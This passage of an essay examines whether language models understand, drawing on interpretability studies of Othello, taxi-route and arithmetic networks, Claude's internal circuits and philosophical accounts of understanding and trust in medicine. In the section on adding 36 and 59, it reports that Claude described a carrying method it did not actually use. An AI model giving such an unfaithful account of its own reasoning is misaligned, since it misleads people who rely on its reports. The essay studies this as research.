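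Such a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by changing that model. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the link between the two cities, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph had features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced these with the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link would not explain. The graph also contained a direct link between Dallas and Austin, so the model seems to have used both routes.

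A similar experiment suggests that some features correspond to meanings rather than words. Researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and many of the same features were active each time. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

These experiments help answer the objection that a system could contain the right representation and never use it. Researchers often train a simple program, called a probe, to read some fact off a network's internal numbers, but a successful probe shows only that the information is there. A forester can read a tree's age from its rings, but the tree does not use the count. If changing a feature changes the network's answer in the way the feature's supposed meaning predicts, the network is using it.

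### A board that nobody described

Some of the first evidence came from the game of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move changes the colour of any opposing discs it traps in a line, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a network only on such lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. There are far too many possible games for it to memorise.

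A network learned to predict legal moves in Othello, and researchers found that they could read the state of the board from its internal numbers. When they altered this internal board, the predicted moves changed to match. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* compares this to playing Othello indoors while a bird outside calls out legal moves. If you then found two kinds of seed on the ground, arranged in a grid matching your game, you would conclude that the bird was keeping track of the board.

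According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which studied the same network, the training games consisted of random legal moves, so the network could learn which moves the rules allow but not which ones help to win. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Mistral. They report that they could match the models' internal states to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models had learned similar features.

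Networks that seem equally good on such tests can still differ. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared two Othello networks, one trained on random games and one on championship games. Different openings can lead to the same position, and so to the same legal moves. The championship network usually failed to treat such openings alike, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced it into unexpected moves. The network trained on random games did well on both tests.

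### The taxi that lost its place

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north" or "south-west". The networks almost always proposed legal turns, and one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers then tried to draw the street map that the routes implied. The map from a network trained on random wandering had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Random errors didn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. When the researchers forced detours by replacing a tenth of the turns with other legal ones, the network trained on shortest routes completed only 8% of its rides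 without a mistake. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas have since shown in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) that this conclusion is wrong about the network trained on random wandering. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal state with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested. A probe also correctly predicted, in 89% of cases, where a legal turn would lead.

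To test whether the network used this map, they changed its internal representation of the taxi's position to an intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then made the move that would reach the destination from there. It never made that move without the change, and made it only 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection. They also found a feature that points towards the destination, like a compass. When they fixed it to north, the taxi headed north.

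The network's mistakes came largely from errors in tracking the taxi's position. In the test behind the impossible street map, the destination was typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. The internal signal for the taxi's position became weak late in a long ride if the destination was still far off. Because the features for thousands of intersections overlap, the wrong one could then become the most active, and the network might choose a turn that was legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. A driver with a perfect map makes the same mistake if she thinks she is one corner further on. This may also be why random errors didn't reproduce the impossible map, since turns chosen for the wrong intersection aren't random.

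When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on a severe detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, so that signal may not be the only cause of the failures.

Vafa and colleagues still seem to be right about the network trained on shortest routes. From its internal state, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections and predict where a turn would lead in only 24% of cases. The network's training data rarely included anything off the best route, so learning the rest of the map would have helped it less.

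### From memorising to adding

A small network trained on modular addition gives the clearest example of how a general method can replace memorised answers. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. At first the network got its training examples right but failed on new ones. According to Queloz and Beckmann, a researcher left such a network training during a holiday and came back to find that it could solve sums that were not in its training data.

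Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned when trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so to add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, we add 150 degrees to 270 and get 420. A full turn is 360 degrees, so 420 degrees is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, and the sum wraps around without an extra step.

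Researchers have used a limit of 113 for these experiments, which puts neighbouring numbers only about 3.2 degrees apart and makes them hard to distinguish. The network solves this by using several circles that turn at different speeds. Neighbouring numbers are 64 degrees apart on a circle that turns 20 times as fast. Numbers that differ by 17 almost coincide on this circle, because 17 × 20 is 340, one more than three full turns of 113, but they are 54 degrees apart on the first circle. Only the right answer fits both circles well, and using more circles makes it stand out further.

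The network started out like LOOK-UP, the imaginary program with a table of falling times, and became more like EQUATION, which calculates them. Its test scores improved suddenly, but Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside was gradual. The network first memorised its examples, then built the circuit for adding angles, and finally removed the memorised answers. It still failed the test for a while after building a working circuit because, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised answers added noise to the circuit's results.

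### Eight months after June

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a related method in Llama-3.1-8B, which is a general language model rather than a small network trained on a single task. They asked the model to add numbers and to answer questions about months, weekdays and times of day, such as "What month is six months after August?"

The model represents the months on a circle with 12 positions, which would be ideal for adding months, but it doesn't use that circle to do the addition. When asked for the month eight months after June, it treats June as 6 and calculates 8 + 6 = 14 on circles suited to ordinary decimal numbers. If both numbers are between 1 and 12, their sum must be between 2 and 24, and each circle rules out some of those possibilities.

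| Numbers in one full turn | Sums from 2 to 24 that land in the same place as 14 |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | All the even numbers |
| 5 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 |
| 10 | 4, 14, 24 |
| 20 | 14 |

Later layers turn 14 into February, the second month of the next year. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how they do it.

The researchers did confirm that the model uses the sum. When they copied part of its internal state from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, it tended to answer 14. When they copied the same part from 6 + 8 into a question about months, it tended to answer "February". Sometimes the model had the right sum and still gave the wrong month. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but when the researchers copied its internal state from such questions into an addition problem, it gave the correct sum 63% of the time.

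Much of this addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Switching them off lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. By the researchers' measure, 16 of the 28 matter for calculations with months, 15 for those with weekdays, and nearly all for those with hours.

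Success at adding hours is some evidence about success at adding months, because the model uses some of the same neurons for both. The model could find February, which a person would do by reducing 14 to 2. But it did badly when the researchers explicitly asked for remainders, such as the remainder when 14 is divided by 12.

### Two partial routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by a method that isn't taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues found that one set of features estimates that the total is near 92. Another set handles only the last digits, and in effect stores the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The first set alone can't give an exact answer and the second can't distinguish 95 from 15, but together they give 95.

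When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This method is correct, and it is how people explain such sums in the training text, but it isn't the method the model used.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model was using 36 + 1959 to predict the year. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had memorised a fact about last digits and was using it as part of a procedure that works in very different contexts.

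### A diagnosis that nobody mentioned

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a medical case. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is high and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They prompted the model for one other symptom to ask about. Its top answer was visual disturbances, and its second was protein in the urine.

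Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. That word did not appear in the case description, but features for preeclampsia became active inside the model. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. The preeclampsia features activated features for further symptoms of the disease, including the two that the model suggested. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active.

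When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model recommended asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of the alternative diagnosis. So the model didn't simply go from the words in the description to the words that usually follow them. The doctor with a puzzling case needed this kind of evidence when a benchmark score couldn't help her.

This evidence comes from a textbook case, and other cases were less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The question is useful because it helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had chosen it for that reason. They add that the model seems to use many rules of thumb at once, some medically sounder than others.

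### Many mechanisms behind one answer

Queloz and Beckmann argue that this mixture is normal. They compare a language model to a jury that sits for several days. New jurors arrive every morning and have only the notes that earlier jurors left on the table. Some notes are expert and others are careless, nobody is in charge, and the jury must still give a single verdict. Each layer of the model is like a new panel of jurors, and the list of numbers that passes between layers is like the table.

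Claude's two routes to 95 and its two routes from Dallas to Austin both fit this description. Even the small networks that learn modular addition don't all use the same method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that some learn an alternative called the "pizza" algorithm, and that one network can run several methods in parallel.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, can do the same task with two largely different sets of internal connections. The task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 has roughly 32,500 connections between its components. The researchers searched for a small set that could do the task with all the others switched off, then searched again while penalising any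 connection they had already used. The two resulting sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each got every example right. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in the two sets combined. After twenty such searches, only 11 connections had appeared in every set.

A chain of three connections was right 87% of the time by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced the model's accuracy to about 31%, worse than guessing between the two names.

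These results show that GPT-2 has many sets of connections that are sufficient for the task. It is less certain that the intact model uses each set as a separate mechanism. A search through thousands of connections might find a working combination of parts that normally do other jobs. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that the alternatives are active in normal operation, not just backups. Either way, a researcher who has found one circuit for a task can't assume that it is the only one.

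### Why one answer predicts less about the next

If many mechanisms contribute to a model's answer, the model could fail a question about density for several reasons, whereas a teacher who sees a pupil fail the same question usually concludes that the pupil doesn't understand density.

| What went wrong | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The model has no suitable mechanism | The taxi network trained on shortest routes had no accurate map |
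| The mechanism didn't switch on | Some of Llama 3's arithmetic rules respond only to certain ranges of numbers |
| The model applied it to the wrong case | The other taxi network used a good map but lost its place |
| Other mechanisms outweighed it | Models failed to balance brackets until researchers amplified their more reliable mechanisms |
| The model had too little room to work | A model that must answer at once can't write out the intermediate steps |

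The brackets example comes from a study that Queloz and Beckmann cite, in which this amplification raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. The models had been able to do the task all along. The first case in the table is the only one in which the failure shows that the model lacks the right mechanism.

A model's success at a task can also give a misleading impression of how it works. In one study, GPT-2 was trained to judge whether film reviews were favourable. It did this reliably, but it relied partly on which actors the reviews mentioned. Replacing an actor's name with that of someone who usually appeared in badly reviewed films could change its judgement from favourable to unfavourable.

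The ability to explain a thing can also be separate from the ability to do it, as in Claude's account of carrying the 1. A model might use one set of mechanisms to explain why ice floats and another to work out the paraffin puzzle. A good explanation would then be weak evidence of how it will do on the puzzle. The evidence is stronger if the two tasks share more mechanisms, and even very different questions can share a lot, as with Llama's 28 neurons.

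### How far the evidence reaches

All these methods give an incomplete picture. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their second network copies only some parts of the original, and leaves out the part that determines which earlier tokens to use. In the French version of the question about opposites, an important step ran through that part, so the graph missed it.

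The experiments also push models into unusual states. Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength to make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite. Feucht and colleagues used a factor of ten in one test. A feature that changes the answer only at such strengths may be one influence among many in normal use.

Most of the detailed results concern small or older models. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024, and both are far less capable than the models that helped settle open problems in mathematics in 2026. Queloz and Beckmann reply that if small networks can form general procedures, larger ones of the same type should too. That is a good argument about what large models can do, but it doesn't establish which procedures a particular model uses. Othello and the streets of Manhattan also have exact rules, so researchers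 knew what a correct internal model of them would look like, which is much harder to specify for grief.

### What it settles on each account

These findings matter most if understanding means having and using the right internal representations, as model-based accounts hold. Training on sequences of text or moves can produce such representations, and at least some networks use them. This refutes the general claim that a system trained to predict the next token can only match surface patterns. The evidence that a network meets the account's conditions is strong for a narrow subject, such as which moves are legal in Othello, but for medicine it consists of a few cases. None of these studies looked at how a model answers questions about floating ice.

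On an ability-based account, the inside of a model is only evidence about what the model can do. It doesn't matter that Claude adds in an unusual way, as long as the method keeps working. Ability-based and model-based accounts can disagree about the taxi network trained on random routes. On a model-based account, it understands a good deal about Manhattan's streets because it has an accurate map of them and uses it. On an ability-based account that requires coping with severe detours, it understands less, because it often fails when someone changes three-quarters of its turns, though it almost always copes when they change a tenth.

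The evidence bears much less on the history requirement, which is that a system's states must be connected to their subject by the right causal past. Suppressing the preeclampsia features shows what they do inside Claude, but not whether they are about the disease or only about what people write when they discuss it. The myth about draining sinks raised the same doubt.

Searle could accept all these results. The man in the Chinese room could find the 28 neurons among his columns of figures, set them to zero and see the sums go wrong, without learning that any of the symbols stood for June. The experiments also don't address the experience requirement, because none tests whether a model feels anything when a feature becomes active.

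## Whether the human case should set the standard

When Mancoridis and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it could explain the ABAB rhyme scheme but couldn't follow it. In people these abilities usually come together, so the word "understand" has no settled use when something has one without the other.

Mancoridis and colleagues concluded that the model had only an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that it could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise that it had failed to rhyme, so its understanding was not entirely illusory. The model's answers are consistent with both interpretations.

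### Failing for the wrong reasons

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two mistakes people make when they hold machines to human standards without justifying them. One, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test of that ability. Psychologists know that a student can fail a test because of nerves, but researchers seldom make similar allowances for models.

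Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. One was to ask the model which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other was to check which sentence the model gave a higher probability. The second often gave better results, because a model can be sensitive to a rule of grammar without being able to answer questions about it.

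In another study, people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. Other models fail because they have too few steps of internal processing. One was asked what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars "had to get larger jars". It ranked "jars" higher after a few steps, but ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher after more.

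This kind of excuse is easy to abuse, because a defender can always blame a failure on something else. It is convincing only if the model succeeds once the hindrance is gone, as these models did. It can also be unclear what counts as a hindrance. For example, models that could complete letter patterns in the usual alphabet did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Their defenders blamed the counting that the scrambled version requires, but a critic could answer that keeping one's place in an unfamiliar order is part of what the test was meant to measure.

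The other mistake is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model isn't really competent if its method differs from ours. Claude, for example, adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a rule about last digits. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether this method works for new numbers, not whether it matches the one people learn at school, so they wouldn't count a table of memorised sums as competence at addition.

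We may also judge machines by an inflated picture of ourselves. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this tendency, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". We would show it if we demanded nearly perfect grammar from a network while ignoring the mistakes people make. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans have no minds because we can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

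One objection is that we have only human thought to measure models by, because it is the only undisputed example of understanding and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept that we have to start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. If we defined an ability partly by the neurons that produce it, no computer could have it, and testing for it would be pointless.

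### Mistaking fluency for a mind

The opposite error is to infer human-like understanding from human-like speech. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins with René Descartes, who thought no machine could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". For more than three centuries only people could do this, so it was safe to assume that anything that conversed well had the rest of a human mind too.

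Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe attributing human traits to technology as automatic and unconscious, even among technical experts. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic language is increasingly common in work on language models. They argue that it limits research, for example by leading people to assume that models should take tests designed for humans.

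Both errors come from expecting a machine's abilities to occur together as ours do. People may assume that a model that talks well has all the other abilities we have, or that one that fails an easy question has none of them. Keller and Eisenmann criticise researchers who drew the second conclusion when "reasoning" models failed enlarged versions of logic puzzles. They argue that thinking comes in degrees and is unevenly distributed even among people. Millière and Rathkopf warn that we can't correct one bias by adopting the other.

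### Keeping the concept as it is

Deflationists keep the ordinary concept of understanding, deny that it applies to language models, and describe the models in statistical terms. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Cappelen and Dever call this kind of reasoning the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* dyed linen and cotton and has no value.

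Deflationists have a better argument from brittleness. If a model solves a problem but fails when the wording changes, it may be relying on resemblances to its training examples. But this is evidence about a particular model and task, so it can't support the claim that models never understand anything, especially now that models have helped prove new theorems.

Cappelen and Dever keep the ordinary concept too, but apply it to models. They imagine Adam, who agrees that Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knew the answer. Adam then can't explain why the answer was right, and has no reason to ask Claude about other capitals. If he accepts that Claude knew, he can reasonably expect it to be good at geography.

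This works for capitals, but Adam also needs to know how far to extend his expectations, and GPT-4o's explanation of the ABAB scheme would have misled him. Cappelen and Dever could reply that such inferences are always provisional, and that a mind may reason well in some areas and badly in others. That is reasonable, but the more exceptions they allow, the less the word "understands" helps Adam decide what to ask next.

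### What the doctor has to ask

Queloz and Beckmann think we can neither drop the concept nor leave it unchanged. They call their case against dropping it the reintroduction argument, and it returns to the doctor with a surprising diagnosis from a model:

1. The doctor has to decide whether to trust this diagnosis, so she needs some way to tell trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones.
2. A purely mathematical description doesn't help, because it applies equally to a brilliant diagnosis and a ludicrous one. The model multiplied numbers in both cases.
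3. Past scores don't settle the matter either, because without a diagnosis she can't tell which earlier cases resemble hers.
4. So she has to ask about the process behind the answer. Would the diagnosis change if the causes of the illness were different? Does it fit what the model says about the disease's course and treatment?
5. Philosophers use these same questions to say what understanding is. So the doctor is using the concept of understanding, or a close descendant of it, whether or not she uses the word.

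A deflationist may say that the doctor only needs to know whether the model matches the right sort of patterns. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the right sort are patterns that track the structure of the disease, which brings back the distinction between understanding medicine and parroting it.

### "Reliable on cases of this kind"

Perhaps we could judge models by their reliability instead of their understanding. Suppose two models each diagnose 950 of 1,000 test cases correctly. The first gets 882 of the 900 ordinary cases and 68 of the 100 unusual ones right, while the second gets 855 and 95. The doctor has an unusual case, so she should prefer the second model, and she can work this out without asking what either model understands.

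Suppose the doctor has access only to the first model, and that 40 of the 100 unusual cases were rare diseases while the other 60 were common diseases with odd symptoms. All 32 of the model's mistakes might have been on the rare diseases. It would then be right about every common disease with odd symptoms but only 20% of the rare diseases. The difficulty in the third step is that the doctor doesn't know which kind her patient has.

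If she has no idea which group her patient belongs to, 68% is still a sensible estimate of how likely the model is to be right, and it may be enough to justify another blood test. But she can't learn anything more about this particular answer from that figure. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) makes a similar point about doctors working with AI systems. Past success is evidence that the way they work together is reliable, but it doesn't show whether the doctor should rely on the system or on herself in a particular case.

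Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, offers a more demanding notion of reliability. He argues that we can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without looking inside the algorithm, if it tends to produce true outputs over a suitable range of cases. To show this, we need not only a good record but also evidence from how people built, tested and maintained the algorithm, and from experts in the subject. Similarly, we trust a microscope partly because its makers followed the laws of optics.

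Durán's example of a good score without reliability is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang described in 2016. It classified people in identity photographs as criminals or non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result wasn't an artefact of the method. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that someone is a criminal, because facial features alone are no basis for that belief. We know this from facts about crime, without having to inspect the network.

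So Durán's kind of reliability already includes whether a method suits its subject, which is close to what Queloz and Beckmann want the doctor to ask. The main difference is that Queloz and Beckmann would look for evidence inside the model if they could, while Durán relies on evidence from outside it.

I don't think this means reliability is the same as understanding. A pregnancy test detects a hormone that the body produces in pregnancy. We trust it with new patients because we know what it detects, but nobody thinks the test understands pregnancy. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it works. *Designing for Complementarity* (2024) quotes a similar defence of opaque AI systems, that their lack of causal insight is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making".

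The strip tests for only one thing, though, and aspirin trials test the same drug repeatedly. A language model may give a diagnosis it has never given before, then answer questions about causes, treatments and what would happen if the patient were older. The more of these questions the doctor wants to rely on it for, the more her inquiry resembles an oral exam. The reintroduction argument therefore succeeds against anyone who describes models only by their mathematics or their scores, but it doesn't show that every good reason to trust a machine is a reason to say it understands.

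### A concept rebuilt for machines

Queloz and Beckmann propose to keep the connection between understanding and trust, tie the concept of understanding to what researchers can find inside a model, and drop the assumption that one ability brings the others with it. Their central term is "sound circuitry", which means a set of features, connections and circuits whose structure roughly matches the parts of a subject that matter for a task. The match must not be just an accident, and the model must be able to answer reliably if it uses the set properly.

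A model understands what it is doing in a particular case, on this account, if it meets four conditions:

- It contains sound circuitry for the task.
- The case activates that circuitry.
- The model applies it correctly to the case.
- The circuitry controls the output.

Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the last condition with this argument: "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions." The conclusion follows from the premises, even though the premises are absurd. Researchers found a circuit in the model that evaluates the form of such arguments correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the content's plausibility can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept this argument than a valid and plausible one about fruit.

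The account also separates the "depth" of a model's understanding from its "hold" on what the model does. A model that has learned only that ice floats, and always answers accordingly, has a shallow understanding with a firm hold. Another might have a good method for comparing densities but often fail to use it. Both could wrongly answer that ice made from heavy water floats in ordinary water. The first would need to learn something new, while the second might only need to reason for longer. In one study that Queloz and Beckmann cite, researchers steered a model without reasoning training towards planning, checking or backtracking at suitable moments. This closed most of the gap between it and a model with that training, so it could already do these things but did them at the wrong times.

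Because many mechanisms contribute to an answer, the account also rules out some inferences that are reasonable about people. If a pupil adds whenever he sees "more" in a problem and subtracts whenever he sees "less", his teacher has good reason to doubt that he understands the problems. Claude's rule about last digits doesn't justify the same doubt, because it is part of a method that gives exact sums. Researchers also can't conclude that a model has stopped understanding when a circuit they have studied is inactive, since another may be doing the same job.

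### Has the subject changed?

Someone who asked whether machines understand may object that Queloz and Beckmann have answered a different question. The philosopher P. F. Strawson raised this kind of objection to Rudolf Carnap's proposal to replace everyday concepts with more exact ones. One of Carnap's examples was "fish", a concept that once included whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because they could make more generalizations that held for everything it covered, and hardly anyone now thinks they should have kept the old one.

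Queloz and Beckmann can likewise say that their concept keeps what the doctor needed from the old one. But not everyone in this debate is asking, as the doctor is, whom to trust. The definition of sound circuitry requires neither original intentionality nor experience, so Searle could accept all of it and say that his question was a different one.

The new concept may also be too easy to satisfy. A small network that has learned to add numbers on a clock can meet all four conditions for that task, although it can't explain addition, recognise a mistake or do anything else. Queloz and Beckmann would say that it understands only within a very narrow scope, but many people would prefer to say that it adds without understanding addition.

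Pluralists accept that "understanding" has several legitimate senses, which may give different answers about the same machine. Chen and colleagues designed their framework to fit this view, and suggest that understanding a programming language may differ from understanding a person. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* distinguishes three kinds of understanding within language models alone. A model has conceptual understanding if it recognises the same thing in many forms. For example, a feature for eyes responds even to the colon in a typed smiley. A model has "state-of-the-world" understanding if it links such features to represent facts, and "principled" understanding if it has a general procedure that unifies many facts.

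Pluralism about understanding doesn't make every claim true, though it can seem to. If understanding an ABAB rhyme scheme means being able to produce an ABAB poem reliably, for example, then GPT-4o either understood it or didn't. The main danger is that someone will show that a machine understands in one sense and then draw conclusions that follow only if it understands in another.

### Taking a machine's advice

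Suppose a model correctly diagnoses severe preeclampsia in a pregnant patient and explains the diagnosis well. Her doctor may ignore the warning if she thinks of the model as mere autocomplete. But if she credits it with understanding in the ordinary sense, she may also accept its recommended dose of magnesium sulphate, as she might from a colleague who explained the disease so well. Doctors use this drug to prevent seizures in such cases, but the kidneys remove it from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys are failing needs less. A model could explain preeclampsia perfectly and still fail to adjust the dose.

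On Queloz and Beckmann's account, the diagnosis and the dose need separate evidence. The doctor can't inspect the model's circuitry herself, and nobody can yet fully reverse-engineer the largest models, but Queloz and Beckmann also recommend testing behaviour. She can check that the diagnosis stays the same when she reorders the symptoms, that it changes when she removes the pregnancy from the case, and that the dose falls when she adds kidney failure. A deflationist could run the same tests and call them checks of reliability. For the doctor, whether to use the word "understanding" matters much less than whether using it leads her to skip the kidney-failure test.

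The patient may want more than accuracy. We usually trust a person partly because we think they mean us well, and *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that AI systems have no goodwill towards us and no motive to act in our interests. If that is right, a patient can rely on a model's diagnosis but can't trust the model as she trusts her doctor. A hospital whose new system gets excellent diagnostic scores might advertise that the system "understands" patients. The claim could be true in the sense that matters to the doctor and still lead a frightened patient to believe that the system cares what happens to her.
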